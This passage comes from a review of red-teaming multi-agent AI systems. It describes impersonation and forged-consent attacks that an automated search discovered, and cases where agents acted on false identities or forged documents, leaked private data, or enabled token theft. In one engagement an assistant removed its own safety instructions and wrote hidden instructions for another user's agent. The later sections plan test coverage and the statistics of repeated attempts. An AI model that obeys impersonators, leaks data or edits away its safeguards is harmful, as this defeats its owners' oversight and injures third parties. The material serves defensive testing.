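That could be partly because a scenario with more agents has more chances for one of them to behave badly. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of behaving badly, whatever the others do. A scenario with one agent then fails 20% of the time, and a scenario with three fails 49% of the time. A sample that one of the researchers checked by hand had about three agents per scenario. To show that interaction itself causes harm, the researchers would have to compare how often each agent behaves badly alone and alongside others.

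The study shows that a program can invent harmful situations, which the other methods leave to people. But the program had full control of the simulation, including the agents' beliefs. An outsider who writes to the furniture shop can't set the payments agent's beliefs and has to persuade it or find another agent that will persuade it.

### A program that learns to impersonate

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) provides the best evidence that a program can devise such persuasion. The attacking agent began by simply asking for someone's private information. After a series of failures, the program that wrote the agent's instructions had it try forged consent and then impersonation.

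Each simulation had three agents. One shared private information with a second, for example about an alleged crime, and a third tried to get it from the second by email or another app. After each round, a separate model used records of the attempts to rewrite the third agent's instructions. Thirty searches ran in parallel for ten rounds, and when one beat the best result so far, the program shared the best attempts with the others. With these settings, one search for an attack took about 400 simulations per scenario. The program then searched for better instructions for the defending agent.

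Zhang and Yang measure success by "leak velocity", which is 100% if the defending agent reveals everything in its first action, lower the later the leak, and 0% if nothing leaks. It is therefore not an attack success rate. The table shows the average over five scenarios in which the direct request had rarely worked.

| Attack | Defence | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General instructions to protect privacy | 3.4% |
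| Forged consent and false urgency | General instructions to protect privacy | 76.0% |
| Forged consent and false urgency | Get explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 2.5% |
| Impersonating the person concerned | Get explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 42.2% |
| Impersonating the person concerned | Verify the sender's identity at every step | 7.1% |

The attacking agent used two messages. In the first, it wrote from its own account but posed as the person concerned and consented to sharing the information. It then immediately asked for the information, citing that consent. Zhang and Yang say this would never fool a human, who would see the wrong address. The defending agent made much the same mistake as Ash did with the false Chris.

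This attack combined persona manipulation with chaining, and nobody had written it in advance. The program found it by adapting to a defence that had stopped its previous attack, as Negev did when he reworded the constitution after Ash's refusals. The result is strong evidence that programs, as well as people, can discover how to exploit an agent's trust in a false identity.

GPT-4.1-mini ran all the agents in the main experiment. The impersonation attack was weaker when the larger GPT-4.1 defended, reaching a leak velocity of only 6.8%. In a separate search against GPT-4.1, the program had no success in the first rounds but had found significant weaknesses by the end.

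Zhang and Yang also tried the impersonation on GPT-5.1, which was using a live Outlook account through OpenAI's Atlas browser. The model revealed a mental-health diagnosis in three of five trials and flagged the consent as suspicious in the other two. Five trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the weakness also exists outside the simulation.

People still set up the situation from which the search started. They decided who had the secret, who wanted it and whose consent would count, and they let the attacker communicate directly with the agent that held it. The program therefore didn't need a relay attack, and it didn't find one. It also made hundreds of attempts against agents that didn't remember the earlier ones. An agent that did remember them might have become suspicious, as Doug did when Shapira made similar requests to two agents.

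### What people had to supply

The methods differ in how much of the work they leave to people. The table leaves out Agent-in-the-Middle.

| Study | Goal | Attacker's access | Map of the system | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dheekonda and colleagues | 68 harmful requests | Messages to one model | Not needed | Judge model, which the operator can overrule |
| Deng and colleagues | Up to 150 harmful requests to rewrite | Messages to one model | Not needed | Judge model |
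| Jia and colleagues | Reveal a system prompt | Messages to the coordinator, plus internal signals in training | Name or function of the target agent | Match with the real prompt in training, judge model in the test |
| Xu and colleagues | One forbidden action per task | All messages, and control of two agents | Complete | Whether the system carried out the action |
| *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* | Left to the program | Control of the whole simulation | Roles and tools of the chosen agents | Written scale, with the harshest judge's score counting |
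| Zhang and Yang | Obtain one person's private information | Direct messages to the agent that holds it | Who holds the information and whom it concerns | Model that detects leaks, and how soon they occur |

In the four multi-agent studies, people either told the program which agents to attack or built the society of agents it chose from. None of the programs had to discover that another agent existed, whereas the attacker who used Grok to give orders to Bankrbot had to do that first. The studies don't show that a program would be bad at this. A future attacker could read a system's documentation, send harmless messages to see which agents respond, and then run a search like Zhang and Yang's on each connection.

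None of the four studies had people attack the same system as its automated attacker, either. Xu and colleagues included attack text that people had written for an earlier benchmark. It never worked on Opus 4.7, but the people who wrote it couldn't revise it after a refusal. They might have done much better if they could have responded to the agents, as MASTRIKE did.

There are also few results for attacks that cross from one outside service to another, such as from an email account to a customer database. AgentRedBench, an agent benchmark, defines 49 scenarios that involve more than one such service but leaves experiments on them to future work.

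## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the five cases where people attacked agents, at least one attack worked through an agent the attacker didn't control. The table shows one such attack from each case.

| Attack | Entry point | Intermediary | Trust abused | Hops after the attacker's first message | Harm | Could a test of one agent have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
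| Laboratory: false emergency | Private chat under the owner's name | Ash | Ash trusted a display name, and its contacts trusted Ash | 1 (0 when the false owner had Ash delete its files) | Ash sent a false accusation to its whole mailing list | Yes, because Ash accepted the false owner without another agent's help |
| Microsoft's network: proxy chain | Direct message | The supposed onboarding buddy | The target trusted a colleague | 1 (6 in the wallet game) | The target disclosed medical and other personal details | Probably, with a separate test of each agent |
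| Newsroom: forged board meeting | Workplace chat | Claudius | Both agents came to accept forged documents | 1 | The shop gave its stock away | Mostly, because Claudius had done the same before it had a supervisor |
| Grok and Bankrbot: theft | Public post on X | Grok | Bankrbot took a post for the wallet holder's order | 1 | The thief took tokens worth about $150,000 to $200,000 | No |
| Now Assist: copied ticket | Support ticket | The categorising agent | The second agent relied on the administrator's rights | 1 | A user read a restricted ticket | Partly, because it could show that the agent obeyed planted text |

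One hop was enough to cause the harm in every row, so these attacks didn't depend on long chains.

Of the attacks in the table, only the theft from Grok's wallet clearly needed both agents, so the last column gives only limited support to the view that such failures can't be found until someone tests the whole system. The newsroom's losses were predictable from a single agent, since Anthropic had already seen its employees goad the first shopkeeper, which had no supervisor, into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. However, the answers in that column rely on hindsight, since a tester would first have had to think of each test.

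### Proof of the wrong thing

In four of the five attacks, an agent or the software around it relied on a true fact that did not show that anyone with authority wanted the action. The display name did say "Chris", the go-between was a real colleague, the order did come from Grok's account, and an administrator had started the ticket agent. The exception is the newsroom attack, where the board documents were forged.

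Shapira and colleagues attribute failures like these to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is talking to, who else its actions might affect and what it owes each of them. They argue that an agent without one tends to satisfy whoever speaks "most urgently, recently, or coercively". This is a good description of Ash under pressure from Alex, and of Claudius after 140 messages about the Soviet Union.

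It explains the theft and the copied ticket less well. In those two cases, ordinary software decided whose money to use or whose rights to apply. A model with a better understanding of its principals might have objected, but Bankr and ServiceNow could each have fixed the problem without improving the model.

### What people did with a refusal

The people in these cases used the agent's responses to choose their next step, whereas a fixed probe scores each response and goes on to the next item. Negev reworded his request after Ash refused, and the false Chris moved to a channel where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions. Long, the reporter who had talked Claudius into its first giveaway, came back with forged documents after Anthropic had replaced the agent and added a supervisor.

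An agent can also give an attacker material for the next attempt. Alex's grievance came from Ash's own post naming six researchers. In another exchange that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Andy. Doug became suspicious and refused, but revealed Andy's private email address. A judge that checked only whether Doug had arranged the meeting would have counted this as a successful defence, while a person would have noticed the address and could have used it in the next message.

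Sometimes a tester found more by questioning an answer that looked complete. The researcher who got bank details out of Jarvis had asked for every email from a 12-hour period, and Jarvis listed six. When he asked it to cross-check, it returned 18 conversations, including one that contained another researcher's personal secret. A red-teaming program that stopped at the first leak would have reported the fault but understated its extent.

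People also compared what an agent reported with what had happened. Ash announced that it would reply "silently via email only" while posting in a public Discord channel. Its owner looked in the mailbox and found the supposedly deleted secret. In the test that overloaded the mail server, Andy measured the growing memory use and confirmed when the server failed. These checks depended more on access to the system than on human judgement, and a program with the same access could also make them.

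It is harder to write a program in advance that detects a failure nobody was looking for. The test with the secret was meant to show whether Ash would reveal it to its owner. Ash kept the password itself private, so a program that checked for leaks would have recorded a pass. The researchers instead reported the destruction of Ash's email setup.

Quinn, another agent in the laboratory, is a second example. Its answers broke off with an "unknown error" when a researcher asked about a study of censorship in language models, and again when she asked about the jailing of a Hong Kong newspaper owner. Shapira and colleagues blame the Chinese company that provides the model. The researcher noticed what the topics had in common, but a test program might have discarded these runs as technical faults.

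### The value of not starting again

An invented example shows how much an attacker gains from keeping earlier progress. Suppose the furniture shop adds a fourth agent, which approves refunds. A false claim now has to pass from the intake agent to the records agent, the approval agent and the payments agent, in that order. The three hops have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and each attempt at a hop takes one message.

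One attacker has to start again after every failure. Each run has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 chance of success, so the attacker needs about 17 runs on average (1 ÷ 0.06). Every run uses a message on the first hop, half reach the second hop and a fifth reach the third, so a run takes 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 messages on average. The attacker therefore needs about 28 messages on average (1.7 ÷ 0.06).

Another attacker can retry a failed hop without starting over, perhaps because the shop keeps the complaint open and asks for more information. On average the three hops take 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 messages, 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 and 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3, or about 8 in total. Both attackers write equally well and face the same agents, so this one needs fewer messages only because it never has to get past the same hop twice.

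Adapting reduces the number of messages further. If the attacker learns from the first refusal at the last hop how to raise the chance of success there from 0.3 to 0.6, that hop takes 1 + 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.2 messages on average, and the total falls to just under 7. Adapting would matter much more if the original wording almost never worked.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the attacker can tell which hop failed, and that a refusal doesn't make an agent more suspicious afterwards. The last assumption is the least realistic. If one refusal made an agent reject everything else in the same case, retrying the failed hop would achieve nothing. The second attacker would then succeed only 6% of the time, and restarting the chain would be the better strategy. The false Chris had some of both advantages, because opening a new channel cleared Ash's memory of the refusals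 while the attacker still knew what had gone wrong.

The attacker in the example could also be a program. A fixed probe, like the first attacker, starts every attempt in a new conversation, which makes its results easier to compare but loses its progress. A program could instead save its position and retry the same hop.

Programs can also apply lessons from one target to the next. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes an automated attacker that targets agents that write and run code. It stores its successful attacks and consults them in later test cases. Its developers found that this memory significantly affected its performance, and that retrieving more past examples made it more effective and saved it some redundant steps. Remembering past attacks is different from keeping track of one still in progress. But programs can also adapt to a defence, as Zhang and Yang's search did when it arrived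 at impersonation after its other approaches failed.

The human advantage in these cases is therefore mostly over probes that keep no record of earlier steps. People may still be better at deciding what to try next, especially when that involves an agent they have just discovered, but the cases don't measure this.

### Experts, amateurs and a thief

The attackers had different backgrounds. AI researchers attacked the laboratory's agents, and Costello, who copied the restricted ticket, is a professional security researcher. The journalists had no training in this kind of work, yet they did about as much damage as the experts did. Majumdar and colleagues point to research suggesting that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, and the newsroom attack fits that pattern. Expertise probably mattered most in Costello's case, because working out that one agent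 could recruit another was much harder than writing the malicious ticket.

Four of the cases were tests and one was a theft. The theft is the best evidence that people outside laboratories will exploit a connection between agents when there is money in it, but it shows less about how the attack worked because the thief deleted the original message. The testers kept logs, and some could ask an agent's owner to look inside the system. Their accounts are more informative as a result, but an outsider without that access would find some of the same attacks harder to develop.

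The agents' permissions differed just as much. Ash could do almost anything on its machine, so someone posing as its owner could get it to delete its own memory. The Now Assist agents had the ordinary rights of the administrator who started them. The damage to Ash was more dramatic, but the copied ticket is probably more relevant to a typical company, whose agents are more likely to resemble ServiceNow's than Ash.

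The cases also differ in whether the attacker had to deceive a model. Long had to convince two agents that a board had met, whereas the attacker in the Grok case only needed Grok to translate a message, which Bankrbot then acted on as designed. Shapira and colleagues distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different kind of system. By that standard, the most expensive failure of the five was contingent, because Bankr's earlier block on Grok would have prevented it.

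### Attacks that leave no record

Successful attacks are more likely to be published than failed ones. Shapira and colleagues are unusually open about their failures, but they list the attacks the agents resisted under "Hypothetical Cases" and define a failure as an experiment that didn't turn out as they expected. They warn that a failed attempt doesn't mean the attack can't happen.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, observe that organisations have strong reasons not to disclose what their red teams find, because the results could damage their reputation. Some of the most serious failures may therefore go unpublished. We cannot tell which bias is larger, so the published cases are weak evidence of how often attacks on multi-agent systems succeed.

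The five accounts provide even less evidence about what automated probes miss. None describes an automated probe that failed against the same agents. Microsoft Research comes closest to a general claim when it writes that single-agent benchmarks miss some risks, but that claim is about how many agents a test includes, not whether a person or a program runs it.

A collection of human successes also can't include the failures that only a program would find. Suppose people find 20 faults in a system and a program finds 25, including 15 that the people also found. The people have found 5 faults that the program missed, and the program has found 10 that the people missed. Someone who reads only about the 20 human discoveries learns neither number, and may assume that the program would have missed most of those 20.

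### What human testers bring, and what it costs

People can bring knowledge that has little to do with AI, as Long did with her forged minutes. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that many high-risk failures require specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply. Majumdar and colleagues recommend mixed teams for a similar reason. In these teams, technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulation, and domain specialists consider the likely effects in practice.

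Actual teams often fall short of this. Majumdar and colleagues write that most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. Such a team might test a payments agent thoroughly for technical tricks but never think to forge board meeting minutes.

Red teamers may also have little experience. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. More than half had done this work for less than a year, their average age was 26, and only two were women. The sample is small, comes from one country and was recruited partly through participants' own contacts, so it can't represent the profession as a whole. The interviews show that skill isn't the only constraint. Participants described resistance and inertia within their organisations, and some subtler risks to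 vulnerable users became visible only after release.

The work can also harm the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red teaming with other professions that depend on similar interactions. It recommends more secure employment and suggests "de-roling", routines that help someone step out of an assumed character after a session. Much of the concern about red teamers' health involves exposure to harmful content, which may be less of a problem for someone who forges refund requests. But persona manipulation requires testers to stay in character, and the character is sometimes unpleasant. In the laboratory, researchers spent more than an hour making an agent apologise, and one invented a threat against Jews for an agent to spread.

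Employers can't easily solve this by monitoring their testers' wellbeing. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that such monitoring can become entangled with workplace surveillance, and considers support from colleagues, family and friends one of the most effective protections. It also warns that automation could make the remaining human work less visible and draw money away from the people who still do it. If programs take over the routine attacks, those people may be left with the longest and most manipulative ones.

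Manual tests of live agents take a lot of time, even before the attacks begin. In the laboratory, agents frequently got stuck during setup, and the researchers had to install missing software by hand. After Ash wiped its email configuration, its owner had to reinstall it manually. None of the five accounts reports the total hours or money spent, so readers cannot calculate the cost of each discovery or compare it with the price of running a program.

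The tests are also hard to repeat. Microsoft (2025) promotes its automated red-teaming agent, which offers more than 20 attack strategies, as more consistent and reproducible than ad hoc testing. Microsoft is describing its own product, but a program can certainly send exactly the same messages twice. Resending them isn't enough to reproduce an attack if the agents remember earlier attacks. Some of the evidence may also be gone. After Ash posted about the secret, another agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, and that post no longer exists.

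## How a red team plans its coverage

A red team can't try every attack on every agent under every identity, so it has to choose which ones to run. Coverage is the part of a system's entry points, connections, identities and harms that a test has exercised. If the testers plan it in advance, they can tell the owner what they left out. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide, recommends setting a minimum coverage before the first attack and reporting every untested area as a finding. Otherwise, an owner who reads that the testers found no way to steal money may not realise that they never tested the payments agent.

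### What the guides require for connections between agents

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the five parts of an attack as Microsoft's AI red team models it: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact. They advise teams to choose the impacts first and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them. This advice comes from the team's experience, not from a comparison with other ways of planning.

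The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) leaves threat modelling to a separate framework and focuses on how to carry out tests, which it sorts into 12 categories of threat, according to an online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*. One category covers multi-agent systems, and another covers whether an investigator can trace an action to whoever caused it.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the phases as they appeared in the July draft.

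| Guide | Structure | Connections between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Five-part model of an attack | No separate part, so a team has to treat all the agents together as the system |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 12 categories of threat | Testers abuse trust between agents, impersonate one agent to another, and try to corrupt an orchestrator through the replies of the agents it manages |
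| OWASP's manual | Eight phases | In the July draft, testers map trust boundaries and data flows, then check whether an attack survives in an agent's memory or tools |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Four layers, one of which is communication between agents | Testers tamper with messages, forge identities, and use a compromised subagent against its orchestrator |

The manual from the Cloud Security Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange gives the most specific instructions for multi-agent systems. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, an earlier OWASP guide had already listed attack chains across agents and ways to bypass permissions through interactions between agents. Microsoft's model is less specific about agents but more useful at the start, when a team has to decide which harms matter.

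### Harms and rules of engagement

Suppose a red team is preparing to test the furniture shop, which now has four agents: intake, records, approval and payments. The owner most fears a refund to the wrong person and a leak of customers' details. Working backwards from the refund, the testers see that the payments agent acts on orders from the approval agent, which relies on the records agent for information about a claim, so they include both connections in the plan. A team that started from a list of techniques might instead spend its first week on encoded messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to decode such messages, which would make the tests a waste of time.

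Each harm needs a definition that someone can check outside the conversation. For example, a shop's payment records can show whether "a refund reaches a card that did not pay for the order." The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends looking for an attack's effects further along in the system, which usually works better than scanning the model's output.

The rules of engagement set out what the testers may do. ZwillGen, a US law firm that tests agents for clients, describes its practice in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026). Before a test, it agrees on the test accounts, environments, data limits, prohibited actions, stopping conditions and how to report urgent problems. In the shop, the testers would use invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money.

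Rules for testing a multi-agent system also have to protect people who never agreed to take part. Ash sent its false warning to its whole mailing list, and an agent in the shop could also write to a real supplier. The testers could redirect all outgoing mail to accounts they control and stop if a message gets out anyway. They also need a way to halt every agent and background job at once, because stopping the agent they are talking to may leave the others running.

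A safe copy of the system is useful only if it behaves like the original. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production. It also recommends checking that the safeguards work under normal conditions before attacking them. If the approval agent already accepts honest customers' claims without an order number, testers learn little from a successful attack about how well it resists attackers.

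### A map of the agents

If each of the four agents may write to each of the others, the shop has 4 × 3 = 12 directed connections. Each direction counts separately, because the records agent may trust the intake agent more than the intake agent trusts it. There are also 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 two-hop paths through three different agents. Ten agents would have 90 connections and 720 two-hop paths.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, places such unrestricted networks at the lowest of its maturity levels for multi-agent systems. At that level, agents also don't verify who sent a message.

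The shop's agents need only six connections:

- Intake and records write to each other.
- Records and approval write to each other.
- Approval sends payment orders to payments.
- Payments reports completed refunds to records.

With these connections, only six of the 24 two-hop paths remain. Outsiders can write only to the intake agent, so they have one two-hop path, from intake through records to approval. An employee who can write directly to the records agent has another, from records through approval to payments.

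The testers should check that the software blocks the shop's other six connections rather than assume it does. ServiceNow's agents, for example, could recruit one another by default, and most administrators didn't know it. A program can run the check by sending a harmless message along each connection and confirming that the software blocks it. The messages don't need persuasive wording, because the block shouldn't depend on a model's judgement.

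The map also has to include anything outside the system that acts on an agent's output, as Bankrbot did with Grok's posts. If a person approves large refunds, that person belongs on the map too. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether false urgency, confusion or a long series of requests makes human approvers careless.

### Where trust changes

The testers next mark each connection where text from someone with few rights reaches an agent with more, or where the message omits information about who started the task. In the shop, a stranger's words first come near customer data when intake passes them to records. The short payment order that approval sends to payments doesn't show that a stranger started the task.

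Some systems check each handoff by comparing lists of permissions, so that the receiving agent gets nothing the sender didn't have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends attacking this check as well, by looking for a handoff that passes it and still increases what the agents can do. For example, an agent with permission to refund up to £80 per request could pay out £800 in ten requests. Similarly, an agent that can both change a customer's email address and send a refund code to the address on file can redirect a refund, even though neither tool alone allows it.

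### Attacker identities and the grid

The shop's testers choose three attacker identities: a customer, a supplier and an employee. Each has different access and can plausibly make different requests. The attacker's text can travel between agents through two channels, messages and the records agent's notes.

Each combination of a connection, an identity and a channel is one cell of the coverage grid. In one cell, for instance, the red team tests whether a supplier's words can influence the approval agent through the notes. All 12 connections, with three identities and two channels each, give 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 cells.

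The three identities are the attackers' real ones. A customer can pose as the finance director, but testing each identity with and without that claim would double the grid to 144 cells, so it is more practical to let testers try false identities within the existing cells and record which ones they used.

Counting only the six permitted connections cuts the list to 36 cells. In this shop, only the records agent writes the notes, and only intake and approval read them, so the second channel exists on two connections. That leaves eight combinations of connection and channel, or 24 cells. Each row of the table below covers three cells, one for each identity.

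| Connection | Channel | Worst likely result | Severity | Main tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake to records | Message | A stranger replaces a customer's email address | High | Program |
| Records to intake | Message | The intake agent emails a customer's details to a stranger | High | Program |
| Records to intake | Notes | A customer gets a wrong delivery date | Low | Program |
| Records to approval | Message | The approval agent accepts a false claim | High | People |
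| Records to approval | Notes | A false note supports claims for weeks | High | People |
| Approval to records | Message | A closed claim reopens | Low | Program |
| Approval to payments | Message | A refund goes to the wrong card | High | Program |
| Payments to records | Message | A refund appears under the wrong order | Low | Program |

The severity ratings follow the OWASP AI Exchange's criteria: how much an agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. Fifteen of the 24 cells rank high. The other nine still get some attention because they could be part of a chained attack.

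Microsoft's model also allows for actors who mean no harm. ZwillGen retells a news story about an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant cancelled another person's hold, which moved its own user up the waiting list. The shop's testers could therefore include honest customers with awkward requests in their tests.

### Dividing the work between people and programs

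Human testers cover the six cells on the path from records to approval. The approval agent judges whether a story is believable, so an attacker can answer its objections and improve the story. Deciding whether the agent should have accepted a claim may also take some knowledge of the shop's policy.

A program tests the other 18. Payment orders, for example, are short and have a fixed format, so a program can try many combinations of amounts, cards and order numbers. The payment records show whether any money went to the wrong place.

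The grid leaves out attacks that cross several cells, such as the fraud with the broken chair. Testers should attempt these as complete attacks. The plan should also leave them some time to investigate what they discover, such as an agent that wasn't on the map.

The choice of program affects what a filled cell means. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for automated attacks, which doesn't itself model an agent's state, permissions or tool use. Suppose a tester scripts a conversation that gives a model a temporary administrator role, removes the role and then requests a restricted action. The role exists only in the conversation, so the result shows how the model responds but not whether the shop's software would still grant the rights after the role was removed. To test the 18 cells, the shop's testers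 would have to connect such a tool to the real agents and the payment records.

The human cells are a different problem because a security team may know little about false refund claims. Microsoft set up its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026 partly to find outside specialists. One part of the Alliance is a network of people who can join red-teaming work in their own field, language or region. The other is a set of unrestricted gifts to 18 university research groups. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000. The gifts support independent research, and the universities don't have to test anything for Microsoft in return. A furniture shop could get some of the same benefit by inviting someone who has handled disputed refunds to spend a day with the testers.

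### One firm's account of an engagement

ZwillGen's testers give an agent an objective but don't tell it how to get there. They also block some obvious routes and watch whether the agent stops, asks for permission or looks for a way around. In most of the cases above, by contrast, the attacker had to work out each step. If an agent can plan part of the attack itself, a tester may find a path the team hadn't mapped.

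An earlier version of the article, on Mondaq, describes a test of a consumer assistant. Using only the ordinary chat window, the testers got the assistant to help them take control of the computer environment it ran in. The assistant's account could edit the file containing its safety instructions, so the testers removed those instructions. They then had the assistant write a message with hidden instructions for another user's agent. The firm presents this message as a proof of concept, which is weaker evidence than a successful attack on a second user would be.

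ZwillGen has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells such tests and the article describes what clients receive. The article omits the product's name and the number of failed attempts, and the August 2026 update removed most of the details of the engagement. The account is more useful as a description of working practice than as evidence of how often agents fail. It also gives the shop's testers a reason to check whether any agent can edit its own instructions, since that ability would make every other result temporary.

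### A record of every hop

When an attack on the shop succeeds, the owner needs to know which agent should have stopped it. For each hop, the testers should log the sender, the receiver, the exact text that arrived, what the sender had read before writing it, whose rights applied and what the receiver did. With that log, they can see whether the records agent added a false detail itself or copied it from the customer.

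ZwillGen keeps prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps, configuration changes and screenshots, and notes when the agent changed its strategy. Recording the tester's changes of strategy would help too. If a tester dropped an approach after noticing a ticket number in a reply, a colleague who sees only the messages may not understand why the next approach worked.

The agents shouldn't be able to edit this record. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking whether an agent under attack can suppress or alter its logs. The Cloud Security Alliance's traceability category includes similar tests, along with checks of whether logs remain readable without exposing personal information. In the shop, the testers could store the log on a separate machine and give the invented customers distinctive names, so that a leaked detail is easy to find.

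### How many tries are enough

Since a model's responses vary, testers have to repeat each attack. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack works one time in ten, a single try will miss it 90% of the time, but 25 tries give about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9^25) of seeing it work at least once. If it works one time in a hundred, 25 tries give only a 22% chance.

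The same formula gives about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of 30 failures in a row if the true success rate is 10%. A team that sees no success in 30 tries can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 10%, but not that it is zero. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 tries without a success.

For the shop, the program could run 300 tries in each of its nine high-severity cells and 30 in each of its nine low-severity cells, for a total of 2,970. The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately. If all nine low-severity cells had a true rate just under 10%, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one had 30 clean tries.

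The formula also works only for a single attack with a fixed success rate. In CAISI's experiment with five tasks, 25 tries raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, 25 tries would almost certainly have produced a success for every task. Some attacks probably worked nearly every time, while others hardly ever did. A team that puts an average rate into the formula will therefore overestimate how much repeated tries help.

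### Why the formula fails for adaptive sessions

Attempts in a manual session aren't independent. The tester adapts to refusals and the agent may become more likely to refuse, so the chance of success can rise or fall with every message.

A team could count whole sessions instead. If it resets the agents and gives each session to a different tester who hasn't seen the others' notes, the sessions are closer to independent. However, sessions are expensive, and a small number of them rules out very little. Five sessions without a successful attack are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 45%. This calculation also treats the testers as a random sample of possible attackers, and a real thief may be more skilled or patient than any of them.

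No number of failed attempts proves that a system is safe. After 1,000 attempts without a success, the upper limit on the attack's success rate is about 0.3%. If the actual rate were that high, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages would succeed about three times on average. The limit also applies only to the attacks the team tried, on the versions it tested. Thirty impersonation attempts in Ash's original channel could all have failed without showing whether impersonation would work in a new channel. The OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare but severe outcomes just because testers seldom saw them.

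### When to stop

The team should decide the number of automated attempts before it starts. If it stops at the first success, the measured attack success rate per attempt will usually be too high. For example, an attack with a true rate of 10% will sometimes work on the second attempt, and the team would then report 50%. It can avoid this by finishing the planned attempts, or by running a new set of fixed size after the first success.

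Human testers need a time limit, with permission to extend a session that has produced a promising lead. A few hours without a successful attack is a poor reason to stop, since contestants in the later Gray Swan contest were still succeeding when it closed. After a success, the tester should continue long enough to see how far the damage extends, unless a safety rule requires an immediate stop. The team then marks each cell as tested, partly tested or untested, so that no one mistakes running out of time for a pass.

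### From a finding to a repeatable test

A successful manual attack is more useful to the owner if a program can repeat it, so the testers save the agents' starting state, the attacker's identity, the sequence of messages and the rule for deciding whether the attack worked. According to NeuralTrust, the draft of OWASP's manual recommends adding successful attacks to the automated checks that run when developers change the software. The draft also pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it in live use.

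How many times a team should repeat an attack after a fix depends on how often the attack worked before. If a false note persuaded the approval agent 40% of the time, 30 failed attempts in a row after the fix would be strong evidence that something had changed. If it had worked only 5% of the time, there would be about a 21% chance of 30 failures in a row even if the fix did nothing. The team would need 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

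Replaying the same messages can also make a superficial fix look successful. If the developers blocked one phrase in the false note, the saved attack would fail, but a reworded one might still work. The saved test should include several versions of the note that make the same false claim in different words. After a major change, such as a new agent or a new connection, a person should try the attack again from scratch, and the team should update its map. Adding a fifth agent with access to all the others would raise the number of possible connections from 12 to 20, and none of the saved tests would cover the eight new ones.
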